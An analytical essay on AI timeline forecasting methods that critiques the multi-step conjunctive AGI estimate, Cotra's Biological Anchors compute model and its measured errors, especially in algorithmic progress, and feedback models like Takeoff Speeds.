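Multiplying conditional probabilities gives exactly the right answer if the inputs are right, so several people who replied to Yudkowsky disliked the word "fallacy". They thought it let a critic dismiss a forecast for having many stages without finding a mistake in any of them, as they felt he had done to Kaufman. One reply quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. This is weak evidence that the method works for a chain of ten steps, because those forecasters may have used it only for shorter chains.

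In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman accepted that Yudkowsky had described "a way to screw up predictive modeling". Kaufman had already revised the cryonics estimate by removing steps that seemed very likely to succeed. This is a useful precaution because a forecaster who assigns 95% to each of ten steps that deserve 99% gets a product of 60% instead of 90%. Leaving those steps out avoids most of that error.

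Another commenter worried much more about people being overconfident in flimsy models than about their being underconfident. Both can happen in the same forecast. Answering 50% or 60% to each question seems cautious, but multiplying ten such answers gives a very confident prediction that the event won't happen.

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum discussion of the paper, shows the same disagreement. Sanders described the component forecasts as quite uncertain and argued that this uncertainty makes the product small. In his view, the critics are the confident ones, because they think several hard things are each very likely. His reply is fair if the steps are separate obstacles, but it fails if the uncertainty is mostly about one shared cause, such as the general speed of AI progress, because the steps will then tend to succeed or fail together, as in the example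 of the fast and slow futures.

### How the forecast's defence holds up

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection. They concede that any framework that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether theirs is fair. They say they avoided two possible errors, neglecting parallel routes and using unconditional probabilities.

They have a good case on conditioning. They assumed that a world on its way to transformative AGI would build chip factories and power plants far faster than today's world, and would already have very cheap and efficient chips. Without that assumption, they would give both lower probabilities. Conditioning can also lower a probability, and they judged that such a world would face more risk from regulation, war and engineered pandemics, though less from natural ones. None of this shows that they adjusted by the right amount, but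 they clearly did not estimate the ten probabilities independently.

They respond to the objection about parallel routes to AGI by arguing that their steps are generic and don't assume any particular algorithm. Their most specific assumption is that AGI will run on semiconductor chips made in expensive factories, which seems safe for 2043. The robot step is also hard to avoid, because their definition of AGI includes physical work.

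The step on learning speed is harder to defend. Sanders agreed in the discussion that if AGI existed already, slow learning wouldn't be an obstacle, because twenty years is long enough to learn most jobs at a human pace. Slow learning becomes an obstacle only if AGI arrives late, say in 2038, with a few years left for training. If the 40% estimate applies only to futures that need faster learning, and half of all futures don't need it, the step should get 70%, which raises the final answer from 0.4% to 0.7%.

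A commenter in the same thread called the whole case "very unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it treats too many things as jointly required. The commenter compared it to estimating the chance that the sum of five uncertain quantities will be above average. For bell-shaped quantities the chance is one half, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. Requiring all five to be above average gives the wrong answer, 1 in 32. Better algorithms can make up for slower chips in the same way, and compute-based models allow for this by adding the growth rates.

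Sanders denied making this mistake and pointed to the conditional probabilities, but those address a different objection. They account for steps that tend to succeed together, but multiplying them still leaves out any future in which one step fails and another makes up for it. The better reply is that the paper's estimate of running costs does allow for algorithms far more efficient than the brain. The commenter conceded this in a later edit, then asked what the separate 60% for inventing the algorithms was supposed to mean.

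Sanders explained the first step's probability as the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". This risks counting the same difficulty twice. If the first step already requires realistic amounts of time and compute, its success makes the next two steps, on learning speed and running costs, more likely to succeed. Those two have the lowest estimates of the first four steps. They can still fail, since a realistic cost may be well above $25 an hour, but a reader can't tell how much of their difficulty the first estimate already includes.

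The two errors that Sanders and his coauthor name also don't account for people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0 or 1. Sanders wrote that forecasts above 60% for the algorithms are completely reasonable but that "we personally struggle to justify anything near 100%". That may reflect the real difficulty of the invention or the habit that Yudkowsky warned about, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

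The commenter asked whether the method had ever worked on historical cases, and what Sanders's forecasting record was. Sanders had finished among the top 15 of roughly 10,000 people in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament whose questions included how efficient a type of solar cell would be by a given date. Sanders advised against putting much weight on this result. A good record on such questions suggests sound judgment, but it can't show that multiplying long chains of probabilities works.

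### What has happened since 2023

All ten steps have a 2043 deadline, and by December 2026 none had clearly succeeded or failed. The derailment steps are especially slow to test. If their risks are spread evenly over twenty years, three and a half years without a derailment would raise the chance of avoiding all five from 38% to about 45%, and the overall forecast only from 0.40% to 0.47%.

Some of the reasoning behind the steps can now be checked against events, though. Sanders argued that learning might be slow because self-driving cars were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite massive investment, since simulators are imperfect and real crashes are an expensive way to learn. *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) that Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. So companies can overcome this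 obstacle for at least one difficult physical task. But doing so took a long time, which is consistent with the worry that an AGI invented in the late 2030s would have too little time to learn every other job.

The commenter had also described a route in which AI first becomes good at research and development and then speeds up everything else. Sanders agreed that this could be a huge accelerant. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Although this doesn't complete any of the steps, it makes a shared cause more plausible, because AI systems doing research could improve algorithms, lower running costs and develop better robots at the same time. The later steps would then deserve higher probabilities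 if the first succeeded.

### Why "and" lowers the answer and "or" raises it

Support theory, which Kruger and Evans used to explain the planning fallacy, also predicts how lists affect probability judgments. In *Support Theory*, Tversky and Koehler (1994) proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Their experiments confirmed that an event seems more likely when its description is "unpacked" into the forms the event could take. People give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "natural causes", though the two are the same. Unpacking the alternatives to an event makes the event itself seem less likely.

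This might happen because people take the longer description as a hint. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had participants take the last digit of their phone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. Participants could learn nothing about family size from the digit, but the average estimates for each digit still added up to more than 100%.

This bears on the AGI forecast because each of its ten required steps also identifies a way to fail. For example, the condition "regulation doesn't derail it" implies that regulation could. Readers of the list therefore see the alternative to AGI unpacked into ten possibilities, while AGI remains a single item. On Tversky and Koehler's account, this should make AGI seem less likely even to readers who never multiply the probabilities.

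The effect isn't universal. Support theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that some pairs added up to more than 100% and others to less.

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related bias called partition dependence. When people divide probability among a list of possibilities, their answers drift towards equal shares. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start with an "ignorance prior", which gives every listed possibility the same probability, and then adjust it too little. In earlier experiments by Fox and Rottenstreich, people estimated the probability that Sunday would be the hottest day of the week. Their estimates were pulled towards 1/2 when the question was whether Sunday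 would be hotter than every other day, which has two possible answers, and towards 1/7 when the question was which day would be hottest. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of that study, supports partition dependence but found that it depended more on context than expected.

A chain is a series of yes-or-no questions, so the pull at every step is towards 50%. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models such judgments as a mixture of the evidence for an event and a prior that treats the listed events alike. Suppose a forecaster's answer is 90% evidence and 10% ignorance prior, which is a mild bias. The table shows her answers when she takes the target as one question and when she takes it as ten:

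| Target | What the evidence supports | One yes-or-no question | Ten yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten required steps, each 95% likely given the earlier ones | 60% | 59% | 37% |
| Ten routes, each 2% likely, only one of which can happen | 20% | 23% | 68% |

The same mild bias barely affects the single answers. But it lowers each step in the chain from 95% to 90.5% and raises each route in the list from 2% to 6.8%, and these errors build up as the steps are multiplied or the routes added. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point about "or" arguments in general. A writer can make AI catastrophe or AGI look likely by listing many routes to it, or unlikely by listing many requirements, without stating any probability that seems unreasonable.

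Putting all the routes in one question helps. If the forecaster divides 100% among the ten routes and an eleventh option, "none of these", each estimate is pulled towards 1/11 instead of 1/2, and the routes total 27%. But her answer now depends on how many routes she lists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders show in an appendix that listing 20 scenarios instead of 2 can raise the answer from 9% to 91%. Those are the shares that 2 and 20 scenarios out of 22 get when all are weighted equally.

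Two of their own steps depend on a similar choice. They got the 16% for running costs by dividing the possibilities into ten equally weighted bins, and the 46% for chips and power by doing the same with seven. Equal weights are a natural choice when there is no reason to favour any bin, but the result depends on where the list of bins ends. Two more bins with no chance of success would have lowered the 16% to 13%, and two fewer would have raised it to 20%. The final forecast would have changed in proportion.

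Asking for conditional probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Fox reports in *Partition-Edit-Count* that people's answers to conditional probability problems changed with irrelevant information, small differences in wording and how the problem grouped events.

Splitting a probability can still help, as it did for the business students in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, by Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996). The researchers attribute the gain to less random error and fewer overly extreme answers. But conditioning on a related event produces a weighted average, not a long product, and an average can't be more extreme than the judgments it combines.

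A forecaster could treat AGI in the same way. She might ask whether AI will be doing most AI research by 2033, then estimate the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 if it is and if it isn't. If she puts the condition at 50%, and the chance of AGI at 20% if it is met and 1% if it isn't, her forecast is 10.5%. Her 20% could still be badly wrong, but asking about more conditions wouldn't push the forecast towards zero the way adding steps to a chain does.

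## Biological Anchors: a forecast built from compute, spending and algorithmic efficiency

Compute models avoid one weakness of the ten-step chain, because faster progress in one component can make up for slower progress in another. The best known is *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors*, or Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote in 2020. Cotra asked when a developer could afford the training compute for a transformative model. *Biological Anchors*, a review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, reports her estimate as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

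When Ajeya Cotra released the draft, she said its estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had concentrated on the structure. Her forecast is therefore a good test of how much a careful structure helps when some inputs are rough.

### From the brain to a compute requirement

To estimate the compute requirement, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation it took to produce one. Because there are several reasonable ways to count this, she used six, called anchors, and weighted each by how likely it was to be the least compute-intensive route that works.

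Three of the anchors carry most of the weight and share a calculation:

1. Cotra estimated that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, with a median of 10¹⁵. She raised the median to 10¹⁶ for an AI model, guessing that the algorithms of 2020 used computation less efficiently than a brain does.
2. From that speed she derived a size of about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network.
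3. Scaling laws, which relate a model's size to the data it needs, gave about 10¹³ training examples.
4. Finally, she estimated the effective horizon length. This is how many seconds of experience, at a human pace, the model needs before feedback shows whether a change has improved it. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while learning to do scientific research might take years.

Multiplying the speed by the number of examples gives 10²⁹ operations for each second of horizon. Cotra's own distributions centre on about ten times that, so a horizon of 3 × 10⁴ seconds, or roughly eight hours, requires about 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Holden Karnofsky reports in *Forecasting transformative AI* that technical reviewers found Cotra's treatment of the horizon the most contentious part of the analysis.

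The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain does between birth and age 32. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds, that is 10²⁴. Cotra raised the median to about 10²⁸, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and partly because the lower figure implied that existing models were almost big enough to be transformative. Four orders of magnitude in this component therefore come from judgment. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives these medians:

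| Anchor | What the training has to match | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation up to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 to 1,000 seconds | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | A network as fast as a brain, with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1,000 to 1 million seconds | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
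| Long horizon | A brain-sized network, with feedback after 1 million to 1 billion seconds | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brain activity since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor implies | – | 10% |

(Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Accounts of the report also differ by up to a factor of ten on some medians.)

The medians span 13 orders of magnitude. The weights, added from the top, reach 50% within the medium-horizon anchor, so Cotra's central estimate of the requirement was around 10³⁴ or 10³⁵ operations. GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model in 2020, took about 10²³ to train.

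### From a requirement to a date

Cotra then projected that the most expensive training run would cost about $1 billion by 2025, and that this cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest country. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, levelling off after a total fall of six orders of magnitude. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed for training every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, up to a total reduction of two to five orders of magnitude.

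By 2040, for example, spending would have reached $181 billion. AlphaStar, a game-playing system from just before the report, took about 10²³ operations to train and cost about $1 million, so a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ operations. After eight halvings in price, a dollar would buy 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, and the largest affordable training run would be 4.6 × 10³⁰. Better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon requirement by three orders of magnitude, the maximum allowed, to 3 × 10³¹. Developers would be able to afford about 15% of the computation they needed.

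Cotra's full model repeats this for every year and every anchor, slows each trend as it nears its ceiling, and gives a median of 2052. She then adjusted the forecast holistically. Regulation or a shortage of suitable training data could delay transformative AI, while a cheaper route could bring it forward. She judged that these roughly cancelled out and rounded the median to 2050. She thought the median could plausibly be as early as 2040 or as late as 2080.

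### How the components did

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander revisited the forecast and used a comparison by John Crox to check its components against Epoch AI's data. He concluded that Cotra's estimates were close for spending and the price of computation but far too low for algorithmic efficiency. The table converts her assumptions into yearly factors. The measured figures for spending and price come from Genewein and colleagues, and Alexander took the one for algorithms from Epoch AI.

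| Component | Cotra's assumption | Yearly factor | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025, then doubling every two years | 2.6 to 4.0 until 2025, then 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Operations per dollar | Doubling every 2.5 years | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubling every 2 to 3.5 years | 1.2 to 1.4 | 3.0 |

The range for spending before 2025 reflects uncertainty about the starting point. Cotra knew of a published run that cost about $1 million, and thought unpublished ones might have cost up to $8 million.

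Her spending forecast has done well only up to 2025. She expected growth to slow to 1.4x a year after that, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts compute spending growth at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the cost of one training run, but they show no sign of the slowdown she expected.

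Alexander also notes that Cotra left out the length of training runs, which has been growing. This may matter less than it seems because her spending forecast covers a whole run. A longer run on the same chips costs more, so the forecast already includes some of the effect. The omission is more serious in a model that tracks only how much hardware developers buy.

### How much of the error came from algorithms

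According to Alexander, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year, but it grew 10.7x. She expected algorithmic efficiency, one component of effective compute, to grow 1.3x a year, but it grew 3.0x. On a logarithmic scale, the total error is log₁₀(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.47, and algorithmic efficiency contributes log₁₀(3.0 ÷ 1.3) = 0.36, or 77% of it.

But the 3.6x is doubtful. Alexander gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical compute, before any gain from algorithms, and it doesn't match Cotra's assumptions in either period. After 2025, her trends multiply to 1.41 × 1.32 × 1.3, or 2.4x a year. With 2.4x as the growth rate, algorithms account for only 56% of the error, and most of the rest comes from the slowdown in spending.

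Multiplied together, her trends for the years before 2025 give growth of 4.5x to 6.8x a year. At the low end, her error on algorithms explains nearly all of the total error. At the high end, she also expected physical compute to grow faster than it did, which offset almost half of her error on algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency is the largest error under every reading, but its share depends on which years one compares.

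The next table shows what these growth rates do to the wait for ten orders of magnitude of effective compute, assuming that growth stays constant:

| Assumed growth | Yearly factor | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's trends after 2025 | 2.4 | 26.0 years |
| Alexander's figure for her forecast | 3.6 | 18.0 years |
| The same, correcting everything except algorithms | 4.6 | 15.0 years |
| The same, correcting only algorithms | 8.3 | 10.9 years |
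| Epoch AI's figures | 10.7 | 9.7 years |

Correcting only the algorithmic figure shortens the 18-year wait by seven years, but this calculation ignores Cotra's ceilings on algorithmic progress. At 3x a year, algorithms would contribute 4.6 orders of magnitude in 9.7 years, while her ceiling for the medium-horizon anchor was three. Updating the growth rate in her model without raising the ceiling would therefore shorten the wait by much less than seven years.

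Alexander writes that re-running a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's figures gives 2030. The re-run also lowered the compute requirement, so better growth figures alone don't produce the earlier date.

### Why Cotra chose a low figure for algorithms

In a passage Alexander reprints, Cotra writes that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this component than on any other. Her main source was the 2020 study *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Its researchers retrained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019. The newest needed 44 times less compute than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.7x a year.

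She then assumed slower progress than this, for two reasons. Researchers had been working directly on the image test, but nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed for a transformative model that didn't exist yet. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. She wrote that there was "massive room for judgment" in the size of the adjustment.

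Most of the error came from the study of image classifiers she relied on. Her adjustment from 1.7x to 1.3x accounts for 31% of the logarithmic gap between her figure and 3.0x. Even if she had used the study's result unchanged, her forecast would have been much too low by the later measure.

Alexander explains the gap by arguing that the 2012 level of accuracy was an easy target and that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where researchers have more room to improve. This is probably only part of the explanation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu of the same set of images, which found a halving time of nine months. That is a gain of 2.5x a year, much closer to the figure for language models. The study's 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so it doesn't contradict the earlier figure of 16 months, but six models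 were too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Cotra could not have used the better number in 2020 because nobody had measured it for language models. But her breakdown at least let readers see that a major component rested on one small study. A holistic forecast of 2050 might have relied on the same low estimate without anyone noticing.

### Is 3x a year right?

The usual figure of about 3x comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted an equation for the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

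loss = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and Y is the year of publication. The first part of each term captures how the loss falls with bigger models and more data. The second part captures how the loss also falls each year for a model of fixed size, which the researchers attribute to better algorithms. Effective data doubles every (β ÷ b) × ln 2 years, and a matching formula applies to parameters. Combining the two gives the doubling time for effective compute.

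The estimated doubling time for algorithmic efficiency was 8.4 months, or growth of 2.7x a year. The 95% interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3x to 1.8x a year, and Cotra's figure is below even the slow end of that range. If physical compute grows 3.6x a year, effective compute could take between 7.4 and 12.4 years to grow by ten orders of magnitude.

The formula divides by the estimated effect of data, β, so an error in β becomes an error in the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Developers don't choose dataset sizes at random, which makes β hard to estimate from published models. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) uses a comparison with experiments that hold the algorithm fixed and suggests, as a first estimate, that the published rate is about nine times too high. Dividing the logarithm of 3x by nine reduces the gain to about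 1.13x a year, and Cotra's 1.3x would then have been too fast. This correction is rough and other methods don't support it, but it shows how strongly the estimated rate depends on β.

Most other estimates are higher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports a gain of 3.2x a year (90% interval 1.5x to 6.8x), based on the falling price of running models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known figures, equivalent to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One of these is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another measures the cost of running models instead of training them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

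The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The paper tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model has used to reach a given score on a set of capability tests. That amount fell by 1.76 orders of magnitude, or about 60x, a year. This measures how quickly developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached, and they can learn from the earlier models. Ho and colleagues measured only improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and left out later techniques such as fine-tuning. The two studies therefore measure different kinds of progress, and a forecaster has to decide which one her compute requirement assumes.

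Epoch AI has since suggested that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress these estimates measure. It also thinks that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. The source of the progress matters for forecasting because data may not keep improving at the same rate as algorithms.

### If efficiency depends on scale

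Bio Anchors and similar models multiply physical compute by algorithmic efficiency, which assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption.

They began by removing improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Most saved less than half of the compute. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the combined gain was only 7.9 times when they measured it directly. The separate estimates were accurate enough, but multiplying them overestimated the result by a factor of 2.7, a kind of error that the almanac experiments could not have detected.

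Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. When they extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, all the improvements together raised efficiency by a factor of 3,360, compared with about 20 for very small runs. Two changes that become more valuable with scale account for 88% of the logarithmic gain: the switch to transformers, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling.

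So some of the measured progress in algorithms may come from spending more on compute, and the measured rate depends on the algorithm used as the baseline. If developers keep training ever-larger transformers of a fixed modern design, their efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a standard transformer.

As a rough calculation, suppose that physical compute now grows 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, and that growth in compute then slows to 1.8x. If efficiency keeps growing at the same rate, the wait for ten orders of magnitude more effective compute rises from 9.7 to 13.7 years. If 88% of the efficiency gain depends on growth in compute, efficiency slows too, and the wait is almost 20 years. A forecaster who overestimates future spending would then also overestimate progress in algorithms, and positively correlated errors like these make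 the product of the two estimates less reliable.

The evidence for scale dependence is inconclusive. The largest network in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the researchers had to extrapolate across many orders of magnitude, and their result is sensitive to the estimated slope for LSTMs. They also didn't test newer methods such as reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues had tried equations in which the benefit of scale changes over time, and these predicted held-out data almost as well as their preferred equation, so their data can't settle the question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models through a common capability score, also had too little data to test for scale dependence.

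*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the training compute of leading models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. On a logarithmic scale, shared algorithms contributed 19% of the combined growth, whereas Epoch AI's yearly figures imply 46%. The study also found that developers differed by a factor of up to 61 in the compute they needed for a given capability, so an industry average may not describe any particular company well.

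Alexander is probably right that Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, since most methods give a figure well above 1.3x a year. It is less certain that 3x is the correct replacement, or that any single yearly factor can describe this progress.

### The critics

Yudkowsky made the earliest prominent attack in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that evolution and human engineers search for intelligence so differently that we can infer little about the compute one needs from the compute the other used. As an analogy, he noted that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would have predicted AGI for the year computers could first draw that much power. He expected researchers to find a new approach long before 2050.

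Defenders of the report replied that Cotra had allowed for new approaches. They read the anchors as a soft upper limit, because a cleverer method may arrive before a brute-force one becomes affordable. They also thought computation was a better basis than energy for comparing machines with brains, since engineers can plausibly learn to use computation about as well as a brain does. Karnofsky thought the report was more likely to be too conservative than too aggressive, partly because training methods could become far more efficient.

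This defence is reasonable, but it makes the median hard to interpret. An upper limit should be later than the forecaster's best guess, but Cotra also published 2050 as her median, after deciding that the reasons for earlier and later dates cancelled out.

Alexander finds that events have supported Cotra on one point and Yudkowsky on another. As Cotra assumed, progress since 2020 has come mostly from more compute and steady gains in efficiency, and the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. But Yudkowsky's doubts about a date as late as 2050 look justified. He had reasoned that AI would arrive sooner, either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone found better ones, and Alexander thinks existing methods are working quickly.

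Yudkowsky later raised a different objection, after one forecaster put his own numbers into Cotra's spreadsheet and got a median of about 2030. He asked why, if the same method can give 2030 or 2050, forecasters don't admit that they start with an intuition and choose parameters to fit it. The forecaster answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Both can happen, and an outsider can't tell from the final date which one did. The risk of fitting parameters to an intuition is smaller for components such as hardware prices, which other people can check, than for the compute requirement, where a forecaster can choose almost any value.

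The blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the report was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, would continue. Alexander replied that every forecast has background assumptions, and that this one was still useful because it turned the trend into a date. Nostalgebraist also pointed out in passing that Cotra had put little research into algorithmic progress, and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. This turned out to be the better criticism, because the largest error that anyone has since been able to measure was in the estimate of algorithmic progress. Few reviewers had discussed that component, having concentrated on the horizon length.

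Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that Cotra used a probability distribution for the compute requirement but single values for the rates at which hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve. He thought this made the model overconfident. He also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, though he wrote two years later and had more data.

Suppose Cotra had put equal weight on algorithmic gains of 1.3x, 2x and 3x a year. Starting from Alexander's total of 3.6x a year, the wait for ten orders of magnitude would be 18.0, 13.5 or 10.9 years. There would then be a one-third chance of a wait seven years shorter than the one implied by her single value of 1.3x. Alexander suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis on such distributions might have identified algorithms as a crucial component.

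The distribution would have helped only if it had been wide enough. The fastest rate in the evidence Cotra cited was a halving every 13 months (1.9x a year), for software that solves scheduling and planning problems. A distribution fitted to that evidence might have given 3x a year very little weight. She would have needed to make the range much wider because evidence was scarce.

### The requirement that nobody has tested

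Better measurements can correct the growth rates, but they can't show how much compute transformative AI requires. Only the lifetime anchor has been even partially tested so far. *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Five years of algorithmic progress at 3x a year would make such a run equivalent to 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 algorithms, above the anchor's median of 10²⁸. By December 2026, no change on the scale of the industrial revolution had followed.

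This is mild evidence against an anchor to which Cotra gave only 5% weight. But at her rate of 1.3x for algorithmic progress, the same run would be equivalent to 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, far short of the median, so even this test depends on the disputed rate.

Alexander tries to narrow the requirement with METR's measurements of time horizons. He argues that the shortest horizon is ruled out because AI can already do most tasks that take a person seconds and is progressing through those that take hours. But METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience a model needs for each piece of feedback in training. Karnofsky had pointed out that the two can differ. A model that learns to write a good next sentence may be able to write a whole essay by repeating the step. If models trained mostly on short steps can do work that takes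 hours, this may favour the short-horizon anchor instead of ruling it out.

Alexander also says that the choice of horizon matters little compared with algorithmic progress. The medians for the short and long horizons differ by five orders of magnitude. Effective compute growing 10.7x a year would close that gap in 4.9 years. At 3.6x it would take nine years, and at 2.4x, the rate in Cotra's later trends, it would take 13. The horizon matters less than it did in 2020 only because growth has been faster than Cotra expected.

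Estimates of how much data training requires have changed since 2020, with an ambiguous effect on the forecast. Cotra used scaling laws in which the need for data grows more slowly than the size of the model. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow in proportion, with roughly 20 training tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. A brain-sized network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would therefore need hundreds of times more data than she assumed, and correspondingly more compute. But the finding also reduced the compute needed to reach any given level of performance. The finding pushes the forecast later if transformative AI needs a network of a certain size, and earlier if it needs a certain level of skill.

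Cotra's own revision shows how much the forecast date depends on the compute requirement. In 2022 she moved her median from about 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had lowered the bar for a transformative model. Automating most AI research now seemed enough, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. She also thought it more plausible that short-horizon training would be enough. Both changes were matters of judgment that reduced the compute requirement.

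## Models whose parts feed back on one another: from Takeoff Speeds to the AI Futures Model

Cotra's 2022 revision relied on AI systems speeding up AI research, which Bio Anchors cannot represent. In Bio Anchors, the forecaster chooses how fast algorithms improve, and that rate does not depend on how capable AI becomes. In later models, each generation of AI helps develop the next, so the model calculates part of the growth rate instead of taking it all as an input.

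This makes the components depend on one another. If a forecaster overestimates how much today's AI helps researchers, her model predicts better AI too early. In the model, that AI then helps researchers too much, so the error can grow with each round of feedback.

How fast it grows depends mainly on the returns to research, usually written r. This is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research and the supply of chips is fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the amount of research that gets done in a month. But ideas also become harder to find, so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The time per doubling therefore changes at each step by a factor of

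b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

If r is above 1, the doublings get faster and faster. If it is below 1, they slow down. The table shows how long ten doublings take when the first takes six months:

| Returns to research (r) | Each doubling's length relative to the last (b) | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2.06 | 0.7 | 1.6 years |
| 1.18 | 0.9 | 3.3 years |
| 1.00 | 1.0 | 5.0 years |
| 0.88 | 1.1 | 8.0 years |
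| 0.79 | 1.2 | 13.0 years |

A forecaster who puts r at 1.18 when it is really 0.88 expects ten doublings to take 3.3 years instead of eight. In Bio Anchors, an error of that size in a growth rate would change the wait by about a third.

### Takeoff Speeds and its 2025 re-run

Tom Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model (2023) was the first detailed forecast of this kind. It still uses a compute requirement, which Davidson put at 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms for AI that could do all the work people were doing in 2020. He then combined seven considerations, including how animal behaviour changes with brain size, to estimate the requirement for AI that can do only some of that work. He estimated that AI able to do 20% of tasks needs four orders of magnitude less effective compute, and that AI able to do 1% needs another two orders less.

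As simulated AI crosses this gap, it takes over tasks in software and hardware research, which speeds up both. Investors also notice and spend more. A task counts as automated once handing it to AI would be profitable and organisations could make the necessary changes within a year. With Davidson's settings, the model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

In 2025 another forecaster re-ran the model with two changes. The first raised the growth rate of effective compute from the 2.5x a year implied by the original settings to about 12x, which Epoch AI's newer data implied. The second changed the compute requirement to 2 × 10³² operations, which the forecaster extrapolated from an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research.

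| Inputs changed | Predicted date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Share of AI research that AI can already do | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

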